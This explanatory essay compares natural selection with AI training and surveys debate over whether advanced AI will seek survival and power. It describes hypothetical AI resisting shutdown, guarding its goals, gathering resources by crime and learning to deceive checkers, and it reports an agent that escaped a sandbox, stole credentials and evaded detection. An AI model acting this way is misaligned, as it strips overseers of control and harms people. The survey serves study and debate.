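# How AI systems shaped by engineering differ from organisms shaped by natural selection, and what follows for the goals of advanced AI

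## How natural selection and AI training each shape an agent

Natural selection is a change in a population that results when heritable differences between individuals affect how many offspring they leave. It produced every intelligent agent, meaning anything intelligent that acts in pursuit of goals, that existed before artificial intelligence (AI). People design part of each AI system and develop the rest through training, an automated procedure that adjusts the system until it does well on a chosen measure. Natural selection and AI development differ in speed, in what they optimise, in the kind of structure they build and in the feedback they use. Researchers disagree about what these differences imply for the goals of advanced AI. Some infer that AI will lack animals' drives for survival and dominance. Others infer that it will acquire such drives anyway, or will come to pursue goals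 that nobody intended.

### Natural selection

*The Units of Selection*, by the geneticist Lewontin (1970), gives the usual statement of what natural selection requires. Individuals in a population must differ in body or behaviour (variation). The different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). The differences must be at least partly inherited, so that the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too (heredity). The population will change as long as all three conditions hold.

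These conditions require neither genes nor a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Lewontin also describes experiments on bare RNA molecules, which an enzyme copied in a test tube. With a chemical present that slowed copying, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Because the conditions are not limited to living matter, some writers apply them to software.

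The three conditions do not always bring change. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes a population in which taller individuals leave slightly more offspring, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents. The two effects can cancel, leaving average height unchanged.

The same chapter gives the simplest mathematical model of a type spreading. Let a population contain two types, A and B, which copy themselves exactly, and let p be the share of A. If A leaves W<sub>A</sub> offspring on average and B leaves W<sub>B</sub>, the share of A in the next generation is

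p′ = pW<sub>A</sub> / (pW<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p)W<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose that one individual in a hundred carries a gene variant, and that carriers leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that others leave. After one generation, the carriers' share of the population has risen from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, which is too small a change for an observer to notice. But the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a tenth every generation, so carriers pass half the population after 49 generations and 99 per cent after 97. At 25 years per generation, that takes roughly 1,200 and 2,400 years.

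Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. In the evening primrose, pollen with one variant of a gene has a 2.7 to 1 advantage in fertilisation over pollen with the other. Lewontin calculates that this advantage, if unopposed, would cut the frequency of the losing variant tenfold in 2.3 generations. Biologists should therefore seldom find the two variants still competing, unless selection at another level, such as on the whole plant, favours the losing variant.

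Natural selection acts on variants that already exist. New variants come from mutation (changes in the DNA that a parent passes on) and from the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Variants spread if they bring an advantage now, and on the conventional view selection cannot prepare a lineage for environments the lineage has not yet encountered. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) questions that view. It argues that selection also shapes how organisms develop, and therefore which variants arise later, in ways that can resemble learning.

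### How an AI system comes about

Most leading AI systems are built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called parameters or weights, determine what the network does. The developers choose the architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect), the data and the training objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to increase or reduce. The values of the parameters are set by gradient descent rather than by the developers.

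Gradient descent computes how each parameter affects the error and shifts all of them slightly to reduce it. A model with a single parameter, w, might predict a quantity by multiplying an input by w. With w = 1, an input of 2 gives a prediction of 2. If the right answer is 6, the squared error is 16. By calculus, the slope of that error with respect to w is −16, so the error falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves w to 1.16. The prediction becomes 2.32 and the squared error about 13.5. With repeated steps, w approaches 3. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is trained by the same procedure with billions of parameters at once.

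*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes in unusual detail how such models are made. Its largest model has about 379 billion parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, the network learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Pretraining text is mostly human writing, although K2-Horizon's developers also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens by machine. The run took 450,000 updates, each using about 34 million tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, says that pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

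A network that has only been pretrained continues text. To turn it into an assistant, or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, behaviour becomes more likely when it earns a high score, called reward. The score may reflect human preferences between answers or come from an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs. K2-Horizon's developers used reinforcement learning to train five separate copies of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to abstain from answering). Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The developers then merged the copies into one model, which took a few minutes, and trained it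 on demonstrations aimed at the remaining gaps. The whole process took 13.3 days of training.

People also step in during the search. A monitor checked K2-Horizon's error every half hour and could restart the run from a saved copy. Near update 199,500, the error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the latest copy, but the same failure came back. Of six attempts that reached update 199,538, five failed there or within a few updates. Returning to a much earlier copy, from update 196,000, got the run past this point. Pretraining included 40 such deeper rewinds. Natural selection has no counterpart, since a population cannot go back to the generation before a mistake and try again.

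After training, developers decide whether to release a system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training the models towards a written statement of values, which the company calls a constitution, and then testing them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Outside evaluators contribute to the launch decision. Developers continue to monitor a system after release and can update, restrict or withdraw it.

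"Engineered" can mean deliberately designed, where a person decides on a feature and can say why, or it can mean produced by an automated search, where no one wrote the result and no one fully understands it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that models learn their own strategies for solving problems, in a form their developers cannot read. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, compares the work to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because people set the conditions that direct growth but no one designs the mechanisms that emerge inside. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the researcher Martin Wattenberg makes much the same point, saying that one can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how it works. Anyone who argues that AI will have some property because people engineer it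 needs to specify which sense of the word they mean.

### What a process optimises and what its product wants

A process can optimise one thing and produce an agent that wants another. Natural selection can be said to optimise inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives who share those genes. This is shorthand, since nobody set fitness as an objective. A mother who risks her life for her child wants the child to live. The spread of genes helps explain why mothers want this, but she need not want to spread her genes, and for most of history mothers didn't know that genes existed.

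The same gap can appear in AI, and developers also have intentions that the training objective may capture badly. Suppose they want a truthful assistant and reward every answer that a checker marks as correct. The trained system might come to pursue true answers. It might instead pursue the checker's approval, which would be a proxy, i.e. something that correlated with the objective during training and that the agent pursues instead. Or it might have no stable goal at all. As long as the checker makes no mistakes, developers cannot use the score to distinguish these outcomes. Pretraining leaves similar uncertainty. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of advanced AI, notes that a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk. By the same reasoning, it can learn to imitate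 friendliness without being friendly.

The word "goal" can mislead when applied to AI. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, even though people say it wants to win. They would call an AI system selfish in the ordinary sense only if it were aware of its situation and had its own continued existence as one of its unconditional goals.

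That condition depends on the difference between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another one. Someone saving money to buy a house has an instrumental goal and would lose interest in saving if given the house, whereas a miser would keep saving. An AI system that resists shutdown may do so because it has a task to finish, or because it values staying in operation for its own sake. The behaviour may look the same in both cases, but finishing the task would remove the reason for it only in the first. An organism can also have a final goal that evolved because it helped genes to spread. Fear of death, for example, helped genes to spread, but an animal fleeing a predator is not doing so for the sake of its genes.

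### The processes side by side

Natural selection and gradient descent have more in common mathematically than the contrast between biology and engineering might suggest. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both as cases of one equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here Δθ is the change in a set of traits or parameters, and f is the force, usually the slope of performance with respect to each trait or parameter. M rescales the step, b covers other systematic influences such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) likewise points out that a standard equation for the evolution of average traits describes a form of gradient ascent, or movement up the slope of fitness.

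The quantities come from different sources in the two processes. In natural selection, f is a statistical association across a population between having a trait and leaving offspring, and M records how much the population varies. Without variation, selection produces no change, however useful that change would be. In gradient descent, a computer calculates the slope for each parameter of a single network, so no population is needed. Frank describes the equation as a way of dividing change into parts rather than an empirical hypothesis, so it leaves open whether the two processes tend to produce agents with similar goals.

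Natural selection and gradient descent also act on different material. Selection changes a genome, which must then direct the growth of a whole brain. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, or some 750 megabytes, and selection can add only a limited amount of information in each generation. Gradient descent directly sets every parameter of the finished network. However, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* acknowledges that selection can change how an organism is built, while gradient descent only sets the parameters of an architecture that people have already fixed.

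Human design shapes AI systems at two points, which Boudry and Friederich call the directedness of variation and the guidance of selection. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, so they can make large changes, whereas evolution mostly proceeds in small steps. They also decide which systems to keep, much as breeders control which plants and animals reproduce.

Modularity, listed in the table, is the degree to which a system is made of parts that can be changed separately. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards, so Anthropic can change the safeguards without changing the weights. This does not show whether parts of the weights can also be changed separately.

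| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Human design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | One round per generation; 49 generations for a variant with a 10 per cent advantage to go from 1 per cent to over half | Hundreds of thousands of updates in weeks or months; 450,000 in the pretraining of *K2-Horizon* | Minutes to merge trained models or change a setting; weeks or months to train and test a new model |
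| **Objective** | None that anyone set; genes spread in so far as they raise inclusive genetic fitness | An explicit quantity, such as prediction error or reward | What developers, customers and regulators want, only partly in writing |
| **Modularity** | Varies; one gene may affect many traits, though separable parts can evolve | No built-in separation of goals from knowledge or skills; all parameters are open to adjustment together | Often deliberate, e.g. filters and tools outside the network |
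| **Feedback** | Survival and reproduction in past and present surroundings; no foresight | The slope of the error for each parameter, or a score for behaviour | Tests, monitoring and study of the network's interior; people can anticipate problems and change the objective itself |

The last two columns describe the same AI system, which is partly why writers who start from the same comparison reach such different conclusions.

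### Four positions

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that drives for survival and dominance come from natural selection, so AI, which did not evolve, has no reason to share them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that an agent's origin matters little to whether it seeks self-preservation and resources, since both help with almost any lasting goal. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares take human evolution as a warning that an optimising process can produce minds whose goals differ from what it optimised for, and they expect the same of AI training. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, so competition between them will favour selfish ones.

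## The view that survival drives belong to evolved creatures

Animals avoid death, and many of them compete for rank. Zador and LeCun are among several writers who expect AI to do neither unless people build it to. Their argument has three premises:

1. Animals have drives for survival and dominance because natural selection acted on whole organisms, which had to survive in order to reproduce.
2. AI training favours good performance on tasks. It does not favour a system for keeping itself in existence.
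3. Intelligence helps an agent to reach its goals but does not supply the goals.

If these premises are true, an AI system could be highly intelligent without any drive to survive or dominate. AI systems could still have such drives, however, if something else in the way they are made produces them. Critics of the argument mostly focus on this possibility.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Zador and LeCun argue that even a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. They compare intelligence to horns. An animal can use either to survive or to dominate others, but neither makes it want to dominate. They think people assume otherwise because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring. An AI's intelligence, they argue, can serve whatever goals people set.

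Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while male elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. They conclude that the pursuit of dominance correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, LeCun has similarly argued that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become its boss.

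These comparisons give some support to the claim that intelligence can exist without a drive for dominance. They cannot show that it can exist without a drive to survive, because all these animals evolved. A female elephant with no interest in rank still runs from danger, as orangutans do. The pursuit of dominance may also depend partly on what an animal can gain by it, since male elephants fight where fighting wins mates. An AI system with a goal might have something to gain from dominance as well.

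The psychologist Steven Pinker relies more on the definition of intelligence than on animals. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and regards stories of robots deposing their masters as a projection of "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he adds an evolutionary explanation. Natural selection is competitive, so human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. A designed system could have quite different goals. Pinker gives the example of the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat.

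Many writers who fear AI would agree that intelligence does not determine an agent's goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. If so, intelligence alone would not make an AI care about people, just as it would not make an AI want to dominate them.

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paper clips turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips. Pinker considers the story self-refuting because the AI would have to be brilliant enough to transmute elements yet too stupid to understand what its makers meant. This objection is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between thinking and wanting. A system might understand what people meant and have no inclination to do it, much as a tax lawyer can understand the purpose of a rule while looking for a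 way around it.

In 2015 Pinker also thought that human-level AI was as distant as ever and that progress was slow enough for people to add safeguards at every stage. In 2018 he still described each AI system as an "idiot savant" that could hardly apply its skill to a new problem. Progress since then has been much faster, and a single model such as K2-Horizon now handles search, scientific reasoning and the use of software tools. But the argument about drives does not depend on slow progress. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

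### Selfishness as an addition

Yudkowsky, now one of the most prominent people warning about AI, gave an early and detailed version of the argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a proposal for building AI that is benevolent towards people. In a section called "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", Yudkowsky argues that human goals have much the same structure from one person to the next, but contain the variable "I", which each person fills in with their own name. Yudkowsky attributes this to selection acting mainly on individuals, and concludes that a mind with another origin would not be centred on itself unless somebody made it so. Selfishness is therefore "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". If so, designers would have to suppress selfishness in a creature that had evolved it, but not in an AI system.

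Yudkowsky used retaliation as an example. A person who is punched on the nose feels a rush of adrenaline and clenches their fists before thinking about consequences. An AI system without that instinct might decide to stand somewhere else next time. It would hit back only if it worked out that someone had meant to harm it and that a counterattack would discourage further punches. Retaliation would then be an instrumental goal, which the system would drop whenever it stopped serving the system's final goals. Yudkowsky did not expect such a system to turn this reasoning into a reflex, because a fast computer would save perhaps a millisecond and lose the ability to notice when hitting back was a bad idea.

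As another example, suppose an AI system that controls a city's traffic needs 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion, and somebody who hates the system removes one gigabyte. The system would treat the loss as a setback to its traffic modelling, but would have no particular reason to see it as an attack on itself. It would still have a reason to want the memory back. Believers in instrumental convergence think a system can protect itself for reasons like this, without caring about itself.

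In 2001, Yudkowsky had in mind systems that pursued explicit goals, which programmers wrote or approved. Today's language models begin by learning to predict text written by people, who do hit back. A footnote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* raises a similar possibility, that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the idea of punching back from human literature without understanding when it made sense. An AI could therefore hit back even without an evolved instinct to do so.

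### Drexler's resource frame

The engineer Eric Drexler restates the argument for present-day AI in *The Resource Frame* (2026). People usually expect an intelligent system to pursue its own goals, preserve itself and strain against constraints, as animals do, and Drexler calls this expectation the creature frame. He would rather treat AI as a resource, a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct. The question is then what people can build with it and how they should organise it, rather than what "the AI" will want.

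Drexler's case depends on what selection acts on. Organisms pass on their genes by physically copying them, in an unbroken chain that goes back billions of years, and an organism that fails to maintain itself drops out of the chain. Survival is therefore a precondition for every other trait that evolves. AI developers instead select parameter settings, architectures, training procedures and datasets, judging each by how well the resulting system performs. Gradient descent also uses information from a network's poor early versions to improve it, while an organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing further. Useful designs can spread between unrelated AI systems through publications and shared code, whereas bats could not acquire wings from birds. A design can therefore last even if no individual system acts to preserve itself.

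Drexler lists five features that are necessary for organisms and optional for AI.

| | Organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Reproduction** | Species persist through it | People can build and copy systems from outside |
| **Self-modification** | Growth, healing and learning require it | Developers can make the updates |
| **Continuity** | Death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | People can start a system when they need it and stop it afterwards |
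| **Acting on the world** | An organism must act to survive | A system can persist without acting, and can respond without initiating anything |
| **Goal-directedness** | It organises the whole creature, since all abilities serve fitness | It is a range of learned patterns, and abilities can exist without goals of the system's own |

Drexler accepts that continuity will become more valuable as people give AI longer and more complex tasks, but distinguishes continuity of knowledge from continuity of an individual. In what Drexler calls fleet learning, many copies of a system pool their experience and receive the same updates. Each copy benefits from what the others have encountered, and no copy needs to last. Many applications also combine several models that run only briefly, so it may be unclear which individual would be preserving itself.

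AI systems could still have survival drives even if such drives are optional. Developers can choose to give a system memory, initiative and long-running goals, and customers who want to hand over whole projects give them a reason to. Drexler replies that people who fear AI carry the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous agent, whereas Drexler need only show that some capable designs stay under control. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable, but it falls short as a forecast, because safe designs protect nobody if developers prefer other ones. *AI Optimization, Not Options or Optimism*, a reply to Drexler's general outlook on the forum LessWrong, raises the related difficulty that the more general an AI system becomes, the more likely it is that people will have to think of it as an agent rather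 than a tool.

Drexler agrees that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and names several causes: reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of the people in the training text, designs that maintain a goal over time, and the pursuit of profit by companies that AI helps to run. Drexler calls the result contingent agency, because it comes from particular conditions and choices. In Drexler's view, even reinforcement learning need not create a lasting drive, because training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

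Drexler also accepts instrumental convergence for any system that acts on final goals, and objects only when writers apply the thesis to every intelligent system. This narrows the dispute with Bostrom to how many AI systems will act on final goals. Drexler expects learned patterns to be easier to change than an animal's drives. This is plausible, but the essay cites no experiment that compares the two.

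### Whether an AI system can have goals of its own

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) makes the stronger claim that only systems that manufacture themselves can set their own goals. A living cell makes its own proteins, fats and genetic material. The proteins work only if they fold correctly, which requires the cell to regulate its interior tightly. It does this by moving substances across a membrane, and it has to make the membrane and its transporters too. Each process depends on the others, and the organism's first goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep them all going. An algorithm, by contrast, gets its instructions, data and computing environment from people, even when its task is as general as finding patterns in language.

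Jaeger's conclusion goes further than Zador and LeCun's, since it would cover even a program that had evolved inside a computer. Jaeger concedes that software can emulate self-production, and that researchers have long known how to generate it in simple computational models. But Jaeger doubts that any simulation could capture everything an organism can do, and notes that current AI does not use these principles. Even if Jaeger is right about all of this, the conclusion would establish where an AI system's goals come from, but little about what the system will do to pursue them. A soldier ordered to blow up a bridge can destroy it even though the goal came from someone else.

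Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), thinks the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. Evolved creatures have bundles of non-negotiable drives that hold across contexts and belong to a coherent self with a deep impulse to preserve itself. Programs have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self. Boudry thinks people who worry about AI takeover switch from program-like goals to creature-like goals without noticing. Boudry quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who sees no reason why a superintelligent AI would do anything except wait for input.

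Deception is Boudry's main example. A moth whose wing markings fool predators does not know what it is doing, but the deception benefits its genes by making them more common in later generations. Once developers have deployed a language model, its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. Boudry infers that such a model only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that professes love only appears to be in love.

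The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, defends the ordinary vocabulary in reply to a similar criticism from Séb Krier of Google. It says that researchers at leading AI companies speak of a model's motivations because doing so helps them predict its behaviour. This suggests a use of "goal" between Boudry's two, in which a goal is whatever makes a system's behaviour predictable from the outcome it tends to bring about. It doesn't show that the motivations resemble an animal's.

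Such a use is possible because Boudry's definition of a creature's goal combines several properties that need not occur together. A system could pursue one outcome for weeks, through many changes of circumstance, without any concern for itself. It would lack a creature's drives, but "short-sighted" and "narrow" would be inaccurate descriptions of it.

Boudry's claim about stakes also depends on the words "once deployed". During training, a false answer that fools the checker earns reward, so the model learns to give more answers like it. This habit persists because it fooled a checker, much as the moth's markings persist because they fooled birds. The moth's genes aren't cohesive agents, and Boudry doesn't require them to be conscious of anything, so it would not be enough to object that no cohesive agent's survival depends on fooling the checker. By this standard, some deception that models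 learn in training is more like biological deception than Boudry allows, though it need not serve any wish to survive.

### Whether a goal needs an evolutionary stake to be dangerous

Boudry remarks that a virus may not want to kill anyone but can still wreak havoc. This shows that something can cause harm without wanting to, but it leaves open whether harm requires a stake in replication, because a virus has one.

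The traffic controller in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is a better test. Yudkowsky imagines a version whose only value is that congestion is bad in itself. It might start running over pedestrians to keep the traffic moving, because it has no concept of this being bad. It does not reproduce, has no interest in its own survival and feels no hostility. It endangers pedestrians while pursuing exactly the kind of narrow, programmed goal that Boudry contrasts with the drives of animals.

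Readers of Boudry's essay raised a real case in which an AI agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One reader says the system stole credentials and set up a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to evade detection, over a weekend and without human intervention, and calls this functional self-preservation. But evading detection would help with almost any task that people would otherwise interrupt, so these acts do not show that the system valued its own survival. They are still evidence against Kaplan's picture of an AI that only waits for input.

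A goal such as the traffic controller's can be dangerous even in a system with no evolved drive to survive, but whether a system has that drive may affect how people can end the danger. Developers can remove an instrumental reason for breaking rules by changing the system's task, whereas changing an animal's task would not remove its fear of death. This difference matters less when an AI system's task is open-ended or when the system can do irreversible damage before anyone intervenes.

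Those who hold the view still see dangers in AI. Zador and LeCun expect people to turn AI into weapons, and worry about lost jobs, growing inequality and failures in applications on which lives depend. Boudry concedes that a system can be worrying even if it only imitates deceptive people. Boudry also accepts that natural selection in the wild could eventually give AI systems real drives of their own, and so supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

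Drexler thinks the main danger comes from the same process that is supposed to keep AI free of animal drives. Developers keep the systems that people find useful and pleasing, much as breeders kept docile cattle and companionable dogs. Social media companies have already tuned their algorithms to hold users' attention, which Drexler blames for addiction, polarisation and the erosion of a shared sense of reality. The algorithms did what their designers had selected them to do and had no hidden aims. More capable systems could become very good at giving people what they appear to want while weakening their judgement and their ability to act for themselves. People may be slow to resist this harm, because at each step they would be choosing the system they liked better.

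## The view that any agent with lasting goals will protect itself

A chess robot can't win games after someone switches it off. If its only goal is to win games, and it can foresee and prevent being switched off, it has a reason to do so. The argument applies even if the robot has no survival instinct and did not evolve. Omohundro (2016) makes this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

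People who accept this argument can agree with Zador and LeCun that intelligence alone does not create a wish to survive or dominate. The two sides disagree about whether an AI that cares only about something else, such as chess, would still protect itself and gather resources.

### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defines a "drive" as a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. The claim covers any sufficiently advanced system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Omohundro uses the chess robot to explain the drives in two later pieces, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

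One drive is self-improvement. A better search algorithm takes effort to develop once and helps the robot in every later game. But a careless change to its own code could alter its goal, so the robot also has a reason to study how it works before changing anything. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by locking the code, because a capable system would try to get around the lock and might build a second program to do what it could not do itself.

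Omohundro also expects such systems to make their preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could pay for one trip after another and end up where they started. An agent that rids itself of such loops will act as if it had a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. It will choose whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the average of those scores weighted by the probability of each outcome.

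The robot would then have a reason to protect its utility function. If an engineer tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would play less chess. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a goal of retaliating at any cost and lets its rivals see this to deter them. How designers define the goal also matters. A robot whose goal is to raise the number in its own win counter could change the number directly, whereas a robot whose goal is to win actual games would have a reason to keep the counter accurate.

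Self-protection follows in the same way. If the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. It also has a reason to store copies of itself in several places. More computing power and money for chess tutors would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire both, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also has a reason to waste as little as possible.

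Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, distinguish the claim that an AI system could develop these drives from the claim that it very probably would. They regard the first as nearly certain, since every step makes the system better at achieving its goal, but the second needs more assumptions. People have goals too, yet many turn down high-powered careers or give up mental sharpness for pleasure. A commenter on the article objected that Omohundro's theory predicts exactly this, because people are giving up something useful for something they value more. Their point about consistency is stronger. People fall for extended warranties, but they rarely lose money over and over through circular preferences. If an AI system's inconsistencies led to equally small losses, it would have only a weak reason to turn itself into a perfect maximiser.

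### Bostrom's conditions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill in a tax return, for example, even though doing so serves many goals. The paper's instrumental convergence thesis begins with the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents", provided the agents are intelligent enough to recognise what would help them. He lists five such things and gives conditions for each.

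| | An agent has a reason to pursue it if | The reason weakens if |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-preservation** | Its goal concerns the future, and it could help to achieve that goal by still being there | Copies with the same goal could do the work |
| **Keeping its final goals** | Its later self would otherwise act on different ones | Others would trust it more with different goals, or it has goals about its own goals |
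| **Cognitive enhancement** | Better reasoning would improve its decisions | It can rely on good advice, or thinking costs too much |
| **Better technology** | It could get more of what it values from the same inputs | Development costs more than it brings |
| **Resources** | It can turn them into something that serves its goal | They are expensive to acquire, or rivals already hold them |

A modest goal does not always remove these reasons. An agent that only wants to make 32 paper clips could finish them and then use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32, but only if it had nothing better to do and the checking did not interfere with its goal. Bostrom also warns against taking good behaviour as proof of good goals. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and then turn against them.

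### Russell's coffee robot

In 2019, LeCun shared *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Facebook, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a decision problem. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the chance is 1 per cent, for example, pressing the button raises the robot's probability of success from 99 to 100 per cent, so the best plan includes pressing it. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

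Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best plan, since they might retaliate. In the same example, if pressing the button carried a 2 per cent chance that other people would stop the robot, its chance of success would fall to 98 per cent and it would do better to leave the button alone. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things safety researchers were trying to avoid.

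LeCun accepted that a robot might have a reason to protect itself but thought this would matter only if people were foolish. He argued that the reason would disappear once the coffee arrived, and that nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, any more than they would build a car without brakes. If problems did appear, people could correct the objective or build specialised machines to defend themselves. Russell replied that companies were already giving powerful systems bad objectives, such as maximising clicks on social media. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier, which Russell took as proof that it had used the wrong objective. They were both right about Facebook, but its algorithm did nothing to prevent the correction, whereas the robot in Russell's example would have a reason to prevent one.

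Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, thought the disagreement was about how much risk was acceptable. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting AI's goals right, but Russell would not. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) complains in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that nobody in the exchange asked how likely it was that seeking power would be the best plan, or that an AI system would learn to seek power.

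Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, recently repeated the argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* He says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that people do not reason like this. Someone going for coffee does not first accumulate all the world's resources. This is a fair objection to the more extreme predictions, but people do protect themselves while pursuing a goal, for example by looking before they cross the road to the café. That doesn't settle whether an AI would protect itself, because people evolved to be cautious.

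In the same article, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues, much like Jaeger, that a system could care about its survival only if it had to maintain itself, and that it would then put its own existence before any task. This casts doubt on Hinton's further claim that chatbots "want to survive like we do". It does not answer Russell's argument, because his robot presses the button so that it can fetch the coffee and need not care about its own existence.

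### How many goals favour staying on

Suppose an agent makes a single choice, either to let an operator switch it off or to stay on and bring about outcome A, B or C. Its goal gives each of the four outcomes (A, B, C and Off) a score between 0 and 1, and it chooses the one with the highest score. If A scores 0.7, B 0.2, C 0.1 and Off 0.4, the agent will stay on and bring about A. If Off scores 0.9 instead, it will accept shutdown.

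There are 24 ways to assign any four different scores, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, to the four outcomes. Off gets the highest score in six of them, so staying on is better in the other 18, or 75 per cent. If staying on gives the agent n outcomes to choose from, it is better in n/(n + 1) of the possible assignments.

The result depends on the assumptions that staying on has no downside and that the agent controls what happens next. The table shows what happens without these assumptions, if each outcome's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

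| Outcomes possible if the agent stays on | Agent chooses, no cost | Agent chooses, resisting costs 0.25 | Chance chooses, no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 28% | 50% |
| **2** | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| **3** | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| **9** | 90% | 65% | 50% |
| **99** | 99% | 74% | 50% |

For a typical goal, staying on is better than shutdown only if the agent can choose the outcome. If chance picks it, having more possible outcomes doesn't help. A penalty of 0.25, a quarter of the distance between the worst and best possible scores, cancels the advantage of being able to choose when there are only three outcomes, but not when there are many.

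*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general version of the result without costs. It models the world as a finite set of states. Each action moves the agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives each state a number. The paper defines the agent's power in a state as roughly the best reward it could go on to collect from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

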